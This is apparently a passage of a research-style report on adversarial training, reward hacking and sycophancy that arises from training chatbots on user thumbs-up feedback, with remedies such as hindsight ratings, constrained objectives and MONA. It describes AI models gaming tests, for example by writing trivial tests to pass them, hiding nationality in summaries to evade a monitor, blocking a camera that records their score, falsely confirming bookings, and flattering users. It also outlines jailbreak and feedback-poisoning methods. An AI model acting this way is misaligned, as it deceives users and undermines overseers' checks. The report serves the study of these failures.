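Developers repeat two steps. They search for the inputs on which the model does worst, then train it to do better on them. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, write the goal for language models as a minimum over a maximum. Choose the model that minimises

average over harmful requests x of [ maximum over allowed rewordings x′ of P(the model complies with x′) ]

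The allowed rewordings are the versions of a request that an attacker could produce while keeping its harmful intent, such as by paraphrasing it or adding text. Suppose a request has three rewordings, and the model complies with them 1%, 4% and 60% of the time. The average is about 22%, but the formula uses only the 60%, because an attacker who can choose will use the version that works most often. Developers therefore train on that version. If its rate falls to 2%, the version at 4% becomes the worst case, and they train on that next.

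Both steps are approximations in practice. Nobody can try every rewording of a sentence, so developers use automated attacks, which find bad cases but may miss the worst ones. They then typically train the model to write a standard refusal. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that a model trained this way may reliably open with a refusal, but often keeps complying if its answer has already started to comply. In their alternative, the attacked model writes its own answer and is trained to choose each word more as a copy of itself would if it had seen the request without the attack. On two models, attacks succeeded less often than with the leading method they compared it with, but the models still refused too many harmless requests.

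Developers can also train the attacker. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft team trained two language models in alternation. The attacker earned a reward when a judge found that the defender had given harmful help, and the defender earned one when the judge found that it had not. A defender could get a perfect score on harmful requests by refusing everything, so the team mixed in harmless requests and rewarded helpful answers to them. The attacker's methods became less varied as training went on, which may leave the defender vulnerable to attacks it wasn't trained on.

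### When the policy does the searching

A user who asks whether a job application letter is ready isn't attacking anything. The policy itself finds the reward model's errors, because training reinforces its highest-scoring responses, including any that score above their true value to the user. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, therefore describe the policy as an "adaptive adversary" of the reward model. As the policy changes, it moves towards whatever the reward model currently overrates.

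A reward model can overrate a response because it wrongly predicts how users would rate it, or because users themselves would overrate it. The two errors add up:

predicted rating − true value = (predicted rating − users' rating) + (users' rating − true value)

Suppose the reward model predicts that users will rate a flattering response 0.95, but they would rate it 0.9 on average and its true value is 0.6. Of the total error of 0.35, 0.05 comes from the model's misprediction and 0.30 from users overrating the response. More thumbs-up data can remove only the 0.05, because users would still rate the response 0.9.

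In a jailbreak, someone searches for an input that makes the model fail, whereas training on user feedback searches for an output that makes a judge fail. That judge is ultimately the user, whose feedback the reward model learns to predict.

### Correcting one exploit at a time

Adversarial training can also be applied to this problem by finding the response that the ratings most overvalue, correcting its rating, and training again. Here are three possible responses to the applicant, with invented numbers. The highest rating in each round is in bold.

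| Response | True value | First ratings | After one correction | After two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the repetition and suggests a cut | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | **0.8** |
| Praises the letter and says to send it | 0.6 | **0.9** | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Praises the letter and adds grand phrases that weaken it | 0.5 | 0.85 | **0.85** | 0.5 |

A policy that always gives the top-rated response starts with plain praise. The developer finds that the praise is worth only 0.6 and corrects its rating. The policy then switches to praise with bad edits, which is worth 0.5, so the first correction leaves the applicant worse off. The policy gives the honest response only after a second correction.

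A policy under a KL penalty would spread its answers over all three. With equal starting probabilities and a penalty of β = 0.1 (using the notation from the first section), the average true value is 0.63 before training and 0.61 after training on the first ratings. It is still 0.61 after one correction but rises to 0.76 after two. A developer who stopped after one correction would conclude that the method doesn't work.

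If each round corrects only one rating, training needs as many rounds as there are responses rated above the response that is actually best. Real conversations have far too many such responses to correct one at a time, so the method depends on each correction generalising to similar responses. A correction may generalise too little, so that the policy finds new wording for the same flattery, or too much, so that the reward model also marks down deserved praise. The example also assumes that somebody knows the praise is worth 0.6, which can't be learned from the applicant's thumbs-up.

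### Retraining the reward model on the policy's exploits

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated this kind of correction. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models: the target, which they want to improve, and a second one for comparison. They train an attack policy with reinforcement learning to write responses that the target scores highly and the second model scores very low. As long as the target's score is above its average for ordinary responses to the same prompt, the attack policy's reward is

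target's score − λ × second model's score

with λ between 8 and 12. Both scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With λ at 10, a response that scores 1.5 with the target and −2 with the second model earns 21.5. A response that scores 1.5 with both earns −13.5, so the attack policy learns to avoid responses that both models like.

The team keeps only responses on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. It pairs each one with a decent ordinary response and labels the ordinary one as better, which requires no new human ratings. It then adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trains a new reward model from scratch and attacks it. After two rounds, the attacks no longer work.

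The attacks worked well against three leading public reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges checked about 50 pairs of responses per model and confirmed that the reward model had scored the worse response higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. One model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to responses without punctuation.

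Bukharin and colleagues then trained policies with smaller retrained reward models, which had 8 billion parameters. These policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with an ordinary reward model. Their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that training went wrong later. The whole procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial examples made the results worse, possibly because the examples were too similar.

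When a reward model scores gibberish or missing punctuation highly, it has made a prediction error, since no user would knowingly reward them. Flattery is harder for this method to find, because two reward models trained on the same users' thumbs-ups would both learn that praise earns a thumbs-up. If both score the praise at 1.5, the attack policy gets −13.5 for it, the same as it would for an excellent answer. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a bad response if all the reward models overrate it.

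In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by measuring how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. They compared Adv-RM with their own method, in which a policy called the Hacker learns to exploit a fixed reward model while a classifier called the Auditor learns to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker also earns reward for fooling the Auditor. When they later train the real policy, they multiply each reward by a factor based on the Auditor's estimate of how likely the response is to be genuine. In the simplest version, a response with a score of 2 and a 10% chance of being genuine would earn 0.2.

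These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 |
| With Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 |
| With a reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 |
| With the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 |

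Adv-RM reduced sycophancy, removing 20 of the 33.5 points that ordinary training had added. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between Adv-RM and the Auditor to biases that both of Adv-RM's reward models had learned from the same data.

The Auditor's success may not carry over to thumbs-up data. The team checked its examples of genuine responses against known correct answers, which don't exist for a cover letter or advice about a quarrel with a friend. The Auditor also learns from human preferences. For each prompt, the team looks at how the response that raters preferred differs from the one they rejected, and treats a high-scoring response as suspicious if it differs in some other way. If the raters preferred the flattering response, more flattery would look genuine to the Auditor.

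Protecting a model against one kind of exploit often doesn't protect it against another. Tamber and colleagues trained reward models, and models that rank search results, on several kinds of altered text. Training on swapped words or characters did not reliably protect the models against inserted irrelevant sentences. Combining the methods worked best overall, but word swaps suggested by a language model still eventually fooled the reward model in 97% of attempts, down from 99.3%, though they needed an average of 83 edits instead of 49. Policies trained with the more robust reward models also did slightly better in comparisons scored by an automated judge, winning 46% to 43% in one and 46% to 40% in another, with the remainder tied.

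More rounds of training do not guarantee progress either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, recommends updating the reward model along with the policy but warns that the two can converge on a shared error that is harder to detect. It suggests tying the process to outside judgements of quality, which again raises the question of who can judge what was good for the user.

### Training the policy with simulated gameable users

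Developers can also keep the reward model unchanged and train the policy not to exploit people. The policy talks with simulated users who reward harmful replies, and developers subtract a penalty from its reward whenever a judge finds that it has exploited one of them. This is adversarial training in the technical sense, because the developer picks the users most likely to make the policy misbehave. Unlike attackers, these users sincerely want help, even though they reward the wrong answer.

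Take the gameable users from the earlier invented example, who give an honest reply 0.3 and an exploitative one 0.9. If the judge flags a share d of exploitative replies and wrongly flags a share f of honest ones, training favours honesty when

penalty × (d − f) > 0.6

If a judge catches 30% of exploitative replies and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, the penalty must be above 3, five times what it would have to be with a perfect judge. If the judge flags a kind of manipulation no more often than it flags honest replies, no penalty is large enough to deter it.

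Williams and colleagues tried something similar by reusing flagged conversations as thumbs-down examples, and their filters had the same problem. In the formula, d was high for false confirmations but low for attempts to talk users out of a booking, so training still rewarded those attempts.

The policy must also be trained with ordinary users, for the same reason that Microsoft's defending model needed harmless requests. If it were trained only with gameable users, it could avoid every penalty by contradicting everyone or refusing to discuss personal problems. The simulation also covers only the weaknesses that its designers thought of. An automated attacker can discover new jailbreaks because a judge can usually recognise harmful instructions, but discovering new ways to exploit users would require a judge that could recognise when a pleasant, accurate-sounding reply was bad for the person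 who got it.

### Training that sets a model against its users

In looser use, "adversarial training" can mean training that puts a model in conflict with the people who use it. A shopping assistant rewarded for every sale is an example if some of those sales are bad for the buyer. Here "adversarial" describes the relationship between the model and its users. The training method may be ordinary and doesn't need examples chosen to cause failures.

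Here the term refers to the harm instead of a defence, which is nearly the opposite of its technical meaning. A company that says it uses adversarial training probably means that it protects its model against jailbreaks, but a critic who says the same of the company may be accusing it of exploiting its customers.

The conflict is usually partial. In the three-response example, the first ratings and the true values both rank plain praise above praise with bad edits, but the honest response is worth the most and gets the lowest rating. A model trained on those ratings would learn some real skill at answering the applicant along with flattery, so the conflict is easy to miss.

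### Outside attack and feedback exploitation compared

| | Outside attack | Harm from training on user feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Who exploits whom | A person exploits a weakness in the model | The policy exploits a weakness in the user's judgement |
| Is intent needed? | Yes, the attacker is trying to make the model misbehave | No, the ratings can reinforce the behaviour by themselves |
| What failure looks like | The model gives help that it should have refused | The user gets worse help, and may be pleased with it |
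| What the developer can repair | The model | The reward model and the policy, but not the user |
| Which tests find it | Hostile requests, scored by how often the model complies | Ordinary requests from vulnerable users, scored by a judge who knows their situation |
| What the developer gains | Nothing | Better ratings, more use or more sales, at least for a time |

Repair is harder than it looks in the right-hand column. A developer who retrains a model after a jailbreak forces the attacker to start again. If a policy has learned to flatter, the developer can correct the reward model and retrain the policy, but users still enjoy praise, so the next batch of thumbs-ups will contain the same bias. A company that keeps training on fresh feedback has to keep correcting for it. The developer also has no hostile account to ban or malicious prompt to block.

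The last row affects how much attention each problem gets. A publicised jailbreak embarrasses the company, so its commercial interest roughly matches the public's. But a flattering model looks like an improvement on the company's own metrics, and anyone who wants to stop its release has to argue against good results. OpenAI's review before the April 2025 release of GPT-4o reflected this difference. OpenAI wrote afterwards that the safety tests that could block a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". It also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as ones about suicide or health, but it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to stop a release.

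An outside attack can become harm from the model when a user poisons the feedback by deliberately rewarding bad answers, so that later versions give them to everyone. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated such a user with 200 poisoned ratings among 2,000. This raised how often a small model chose a planted falsehood on multiple-choice questions from 5% to as much as 65%, but its open-ended answers about the same subject did not change at that scale.

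### Tests that look for the wrong failure

A standard jailbreak test sends the model harmful requests and counts how often it complies. According to *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), many tests for young users work similarly, looking for openly prohibited content and treating a refusal as safe. In the paper's example, a teenager wants to fit in at school, and their chatbot encourages them to withdraw from their peers. No sentence in such a reply would break a content rule.

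Testing the underlying model can also miss what a company's product adds to it. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, point out that existing safety tests don't measure product behaviour shaped by a drive for engagement. Their test puts companion apps and general chatbots through the same multi-turn conversations with a user in a suicidal crisis, and scores whether each one recognises the risk and how it intervenes.

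The information given to the judge about the user also matters. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice about health and money. People with professional experience in these fields wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A language model then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the person in the profile.

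The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. Scores for users with low vulnerability stayed the same or rose slightly. The researchers then added up to five facts about the user to the question, but this did not fully close the gap, whether they chose facts that professionals considered relevant or facts that users said they would mention.

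The judge's scores had no large-scale check against human experts, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The study also doesn't show manipulation. In the first experiment the models knew nothing about the users, so they couldn't have targeted anyone. The study does show that a judge that assumes an average user can approve an answer that would be dangerous for a particular one. The same error would help a policy that exploited only vulnerable users avoid detection.

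A test has to compare users to detect targeting. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) does this for customer-service assistants whose operator has secretly told them to push one of two options. Each customer message comes in two versions, one that reveals a vulnerability and a matched control that states the opposite. The test counts a reply as exploitative if it uses the customer's disclosure as a reason to take an option that the model would not otherwise recommend. Sympathising or mentioning costs is not enough.

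The test then measures how much more the hidden goal raises exploitation for vulnerable customers than for the controls. Suppose the goal raises the rate from 2% to 22% for vulnerable customers and from 2% to 7% for the controls. The difference is 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points. Subtracting removes the pushiness that the assistant shows to everyone and leaves the part of the increase that depends on the vulnerability.

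In that study, the operator's instructions create the conflict of interest. A similar test could measure the effects of feedback training by comparing a model before and after training, instead of an assistant without and with a hidden goal. For the therapy model that targeted 2% of users, this test would work better than the public benchmarks it passed, but only if the test messages contained the cue the model had learned.

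### Why success on one problem doesn't carry over

A model could be perfectly robust to jailbreaks and still flatter every user. The formula for adversarial training averages over harmful requests, which don't include questions like "Is my letter ready?", so the model could bring the worst-case probability of compliance to zero without changing its answers to such questions. Conversely, a model that never took advantage of anyone's judgement could still give an attacker accurate instructions for something dangerous. The attacker would have good reason to be satisfied, and other people would suffer the harm.

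Outside attacks and harm from the model also call for different responses. Refusal is usually an acceptable answer to an attack, so developers can train on refusals without knowing much about the person asking. Training a model to refuse more often would not help the applicant, who needs an honest opinion of the letter, or someone whose booking has failed, who needs to hear about it and find another flight.

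In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) make the best argument for treating the two problems together. They argue that in both cases irrelevant text in the prompt, such as a user's mistaken opinion or the wrapping around a harmful request, changes an answer the model would otherwise get right. They therefore record the model's answer to the plain prompt and train it to give the same answer when the irrelevant text is there.

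For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%, though the model also refused many more harmless requests that looked dangerous. In the sycophancy experiments, it made models less likely to adopt a wrong answer suggested by the user, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

But the researchers trained and tested for the two problems separately, so the results show that one method can address both, without showing that fixing one fixes the other. The method also assumes that the model already behaves well on the plain prompt, and feedback training can spoil that behaviour. A model that has learned to report failed bookings as successful does so without any misleading text from the user, so it has no honest answer to copy. Personal information is also sometimes relevant. A user's history of addiction should change the advice they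 get, and a model trained to ignore it would be less prone to one kind of manipulation but worse at helping.

Defenses against other forms of reward hacking may carry over to sycophancy better than defenses against jailbreaks do. Beigi and colleagues trained a Hacker model only to cheat on programming tests, and its sycophancy rose by 22.5% even though it got no reward for flattery. An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit also helped suppress others. Flattery and cheating on tests both exploit errors in the reward, whereas a jailbreak exploits an error in how the model responds to a prompt.

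The two goals can also conflict, because approval signals tend to penalise refusals, as Meta's hearts did, while training against attackers is meant to strengthen refusals.

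## Ways to weaken the incentive

Besides correcting a reward model's errors, developers can change when people give ratings, how training uses those ratings, or whether the ratings count as a reward.

### Rating after the outcome

An immediate rating depends on the user's forecast, which the assistant can influence. Liang and colleagues remove this influence by telling the rater what happened before asking for a rating. Real outcomes take time, and letting people make bad purchases for the sake of training data would be hard to justify, so they simulate the outcomes:

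1. A simulated shopper asks the assistant about three products. Only the assistant can see their features.
2. The shopper buys one of them, or nothing.
3. Another language model, called the world model, works out the consequences, such as whether the television has the resolution the shopper needed.
4. The shopper compares two such episodes, knowing how each turned out, and training favours what the assistant did in the better one.

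The researchers score the purchase separately from the shopper's satisfaction. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable product scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $1,800 when a $1,500 television would have done scores 0.83. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

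| Ratings used in training | Satisfaction | Value of the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Even the small model simulated outcomes well enough to make the average purchase worthwhile. It predicts outcomes less accurately, but the assistant can't exploit its mistakes as long as the simulator doesn't see the conversation. If the assistant calls an ordinary television 8K, the shopper may expect an 8K television, but the simulated delivery is still an ordinary one.

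The team then tested two trained versions of Llama 3 on 200 people. Participants shopped with one of the assistants, rated it, learned whether their purchase met the requirements, and rated it again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
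| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A survey at the end of the conversation would have found the two assistants about equally good.

This method suits shopping because a product either has the feature or doesn't. Simulating an employer's reaction to a job application is harder, and the simulation has to run long enough to reach the consequences that matter. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping after N steps is at most γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards per step, where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50.

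Participants who didn't buy anything received no new information before their second rating. This kind of hindsight feedback therefore can't penalise an assistant for talking someone out of a good purchase. The simulated booking assistant learned to do something similar when a filter blocked its false confirmations.

An easier remedy is to show raters more of what the assistant did. A travel app could display the booking tool's error message next to the assistant's reply. If seeing the error had the same effect on ratings as missing the flight, the earlier threshold of about 82% would apply here too. However, many users won't open a log, and showing more of the work can also reward padding, as Lang and colleagues showed with their installation example.

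### Correcting for biased ratings

Developers could also keep the ratings and correct them statistically. Some biases are much easier to correct than others.

The easiest problem to correct is the bias in who responds. Suppose a chatbot gives 8,000 good answers and 2,000 bad ones, and users react to 1% of the good answers and 10% of the bad. The company receives 80 thumbs-ups and 200 thumbs-downs, so only 29% of the feedback is positive although 80% of the answers were good. If the company knows the two reaction rates, it can divide each count by its rate and recover the 80%. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes a more elaborate version that groups conversations by topic and estimates reaction rates and quality for each group. Raw feedback could be 40 to 50 percentage points off the true quality, while the corrected estimates stayed within 4 to 13 points. The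 method requires prior knowledge of how people use the feedback buttons, and the paper warns against expecting any correction to work without it.

This correction recovers the number of users who were pleased, including those pleased by flattery. Developers can change what the reward model learns about flattery by adding counterexamples. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds pairs in which one response has been altered to show an unwanted feature, such as excessive agreement, and labels that response as worse. If raters had picked the flattering response in 620 of 1,000 pairs, adding 240 pairs in which it is labeled worse would balance the counts at 620 each. Like the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues derived, this method requires someone to decide which agreement is excessive, and adding too many pairs would teach the model to withhold deserved praise.

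Ideally, a company would work out each user's bias from their behaviour and adjust for it. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that this can be impossible. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, but may misperceive them. If an option succeeds with probability μ, and the user sees a share u of successes and a share v of failures as successes, it appears to succeed with probability

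uμ + v(1 − μ)

A user who recognises every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes will see advice that works 40% of the time as working 70% of the time. On average, this user will make the same choices as a user who judges every outcome correctly and whose advice does work 70% of the time, so no amount of data on their choices can distinguish the two.

Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. An observer can detect it by making a favoured option fail repeatedly, because an unbiased user gives up on the option while a strongly biased one explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. To run this test, a chatbot company would have to give people bad answers deliberately. The impossibility result also assumes that the observer sees only choices. A company that knows whether its advice worked has the information that observer lacks,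 which is another reason to collect data on outcomes.

### Limits instead of weights

Most commercial systems add up several scores, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another. If hearts and safety have equal weights, a response whose predicted chance of a heart is 0.2 higher can score 0.1 lower on safety and still get a higher total. Meta's researchers tried several weights for hearts and found that adjusting the weight was effective at limiting the damage, but Han and colleagues describe fully preventing reward hacking as an open problem.

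A constrained objective sets a limit instead:

maximise the average user rating, subject to a harm rate no higher than c

In practice, training penalizes harmful responses and adjusts the penalty as it goes, raising it while the measured harm rate is above the limit c and lowering it when the rate is below. Extra hearts, however many, then can't make up for a harm rate above the limit. If Meta had required its two heart-trained models to have no more safety violations than the version trained without hearts, both would have failed.

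A model can meet a limit on the average rate of harm even if the harm is concentrated in a few users. If 2% of users are gameable and the model exploits them in half of their conversations, 1% of all conversations are harmful, which would satisfy a 1% limit. The developer would need separate limits for different kinds of users, and would have to know which kinds matter. The limit also applies only to harm that a judge detects. If the judge catches 30% of cases, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of about 3.3%. Safety data and judge filters had similar gaps in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

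### Removing the reward for changing the person

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) consider things that a system should not use as a means to an end, such as a person's preferences or political beliefs. They call such a thing a "delicate state" if it is hard to say what it should be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it.

In their toy example, an agent tries to get an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into the river. Ordinary training teaches it to push. The alternative is to score each action as if it had its usual effects on everything except the delicate state, which is set to what it would have been under some default action. Here, that means scoring the short way as if the person were still on the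 path, so it earns nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will still take the short way, since the method removes only the reward for causing the fall.

The same rule removes a recommender's incentive to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If training holds his starting preferences fixed, three items score −300 instead of +100.

The researchers tested the idea on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. They changed the score that decides which systems are copied or replaced so that it ignored gains from shifts in users' interests. Interests then drifted more slowly, with hardly any loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Some drift remained because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they were shown, even when the recommendations were random. Since removing an incentive to change people doesn't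 prevent changes that happen as a side effect, the researchers add a third condition, that the delicate state should be "stable", meaning unlikely to suffer harm unless something is trying to cause it.

To apply this to a chatbot, the developer has to estimate how the user would have changed under the default action, which experiments can't determine beyond a single step without further assumptions. The developer also has to decide what counts as delicate. If it includes the applicant's belief that their letter is ready, a helpful correction gets no credit for changing their mind, and praise looks even better. If it includes only lasting preferences, training still rewards flattery that appeals to a taste for praise the applicant already had. The method is therefore aimed more at Bob's conversion than at everyday sycophancy. It would also stop the fitness assistant from nudging the tired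 woman, even though she would later have been glad of the nudge.

### Short horizons with someone else's foresight

A short horizon removes the incentive to cultivate dependence, but also the incentive to make useful plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, add the foresight back through an overseer. The system maximises

immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what it led to. Consider two replies to a lonely user, with invented scores:

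| Reply | Rating now | Later ratings it leads to | Overseer's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers comfort and suggests calling a friend | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Presents the chatbot as the only one who understands | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

Ordinary training over a long horizon adds the first two columns, so the second reply scores higher, 1.3 to 0.9. MONA adds the first and last columns, so the first reply scores higher, 0.8 to 0.2. MONA works here if the overseer sees no good reason for the second reply, even without recognising a scheme to make the user dependent.

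In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed those tests but failed better ones. When trained with MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better code.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor didn't detect this. Under MONA, the model didn't learn to do this. A third experiment, in a simple grid, gave a similar result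 with an agent that could block the camera recording its score.

The drawback is that the system also won't learn good plans that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they expect developers to be able to detect and correct reward hacking in those systems for now. They also say that MONA can't solve sycophancy within a single reply, because there the immediate reward is itself the problem. The system still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval, so it matters a great deal whether that is the user or someone else.

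They also object to hindsight ratings. Once approval depends on outcomes, even simulated ones, a system can earn it through a plan that nobody understands. In a variant of the loan experiment, approval came from letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result, and the model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries.

The two papers address different failures. A false claim about a television is a single step with a checkable result, so hindsight seems the better remedy. Dependence that grows over a month of conversations is closer to the problem MONA is meant for. The two methods are awkward to combine because raters must look at outcomes when using hindsight but must not under MONA.

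Even when training uses a short horizon, evaluation can easily lengthen it again. In Meta's engagement training, Nie and colleagues optimised one reply at a time on fixed conversation histories, which resembles the myopic optimisation in MONA. But Meta then judged each version by a week of engagement, so a version that encouraged users to come back could still do better.

### Should user feedback be a reward at all?

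After OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update, some critics argued that the company should stop training on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs and use them only to assess its models. Their main reason is that the thumbs-up rate is a useful check only on a model that was never trained on thumbs-ups.

Developers who use feedback as a reward, such as the teams at Meta and Cursor, reply that it contains information they can't get elsewhere. Experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues partly support this claim, but it is as much a reason to read the feedback as to train on it.

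Using feedback only to assess models makes the incentive much weaker but doesn't remove it, because companies still use the feedback to choose between versions. Picking the best of ten versions by thumbs-up rate passes on at most 3.3 bits of information about what users reward (the base-2 logarithm of ten). Training on a million rated messages can pass on far more, including which kinds of user reward which kinds of reply. The incentive from choosing between versions builds up if a company does it every few hours.

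A company that uses feedback this way also has to review conversations that users rated highly. Users who were flattered or given a false booking confirmation give thumbs-ups, so a team that reads only the thumbs-downs will never see those conversations. The team could check a random sample of them against the tool's records, or have someone with relevant expertise read the advice.

Meta's character team used its predictors of user reactions only to help select training examples. It also compared how often surface features, such as emojis or the phrase "I feel like", appeared in preferred and rejected responses, and checked whether they became more common after each stage of training. A check like this could have flagged the word "bye" before Meta trained its other chatbot on users' heart reactions. It is less useful for detecting flattery, which has no fixed wording.

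The case for using feedback as a reward is strongest where bad results can be detected without relying on the user's opinion, as when code fails to run. Such checks are rare for personal advice, so the critics' position seems safer there.

### Tests that can find the harm

The tests most likely to catch feedback gaming use the same kinds of conversation as the training data, including any information the model had about each user. A developer can also compare reward-model scores on users' conversations with scores on internal ones. After version 12 failed, Meta began to treat a widening gap between the two as a warning, alongside its limit on win rates.

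A more direct test, like the one for customer-service assistants, changes only how vulnerable the user appears. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) has a suitable set-up, in which each message contains summaries of the user's past conversations and asks whether a delusional idea is true. One summary reveals whether the user trusts AI or is sceptical of it. The researchers expected a model rewarded for pleasing such users to agree with the trusting ones and contradict the sceptical ones. They optimise the model's written instructions instead of its parameters, so a person can read the strategy the reward favours. A developer could run a similar search before training to see what a proposed reward encourages, although training the parameters might find strategies that nobody could put into words.

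Matched tests need relatively few conversations. If a model validates delusions for 5% of trusting users and 2% of sceptical ones, about 600 test conversations with each kind of user would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the tester must guess which cue the model responds to, and it could be something as irrelevant as a favourite colour.

Neither kind of test shows what happens to people over months. To find out, a company could randomly assign users to models trained with or without user feedback and later ask how they are doing. The study need not be large. Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference of 0.19 points in satisfaction with social life. If answers to that question have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, about 625 people per model would be enough to detect a difference of that size reliably. The questions should cover more than satisfaction with the chatbot,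 because someone it has persuaded of a conspiracy theory may be very satisfied with it. They could ask about sleep, money, friendships and whether the advice worked. If the company then trained on the answers, the model would have an incentive to influence those too.

### What developers have put in writing

OpenAI describes its Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

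The revised Spec directly addresses the central problem of approval training. It criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", in a passage quoted by the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Under the Spec, the model should consider how users might respond to information they lack or consequences they have overlooked. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might regret sending, much like the messages that some Claude users later disowned. The model may mention this risk, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide on reflection as the user's actual decision. Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar in substance to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases.

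OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters.

An OpenAI spokesperson also argues in Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) that warmth and sycophancy come from different behaviours, which the company can train and test independently. That may be right about sycophancy, but it doesn't address attachment, which warmer models increased over the month of the British trial. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of users in a given week sent messages suggesting heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is about 1.2 million people, based on the same user numbers as the earlier figure of 560,000.

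Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to flatter people and not to optimise for engagement or reliance. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it.

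Meta's stated goal for its character chatbots was to increase engagement. According to its account of the project, Meta set limits on harmful content and on how far training could push the reward model's score, but not on how much people use the product.

These documents can also affect training directly. Anthropic uses its constitution to generate and grade training data, and OpenAI includes compliance with its published rules among the scores in its reward. Both practices add a training signal that can outweigh a preference for flattery. Neither removes thumbs-ups from a reward that already contains them, and the balance depends on weights that outsiders can't see. Grading by values can also increase inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a slight increase from rubrics for well-meant values such as empathy, and a careless rubric for "care" could have the same effect.

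### What the law requires

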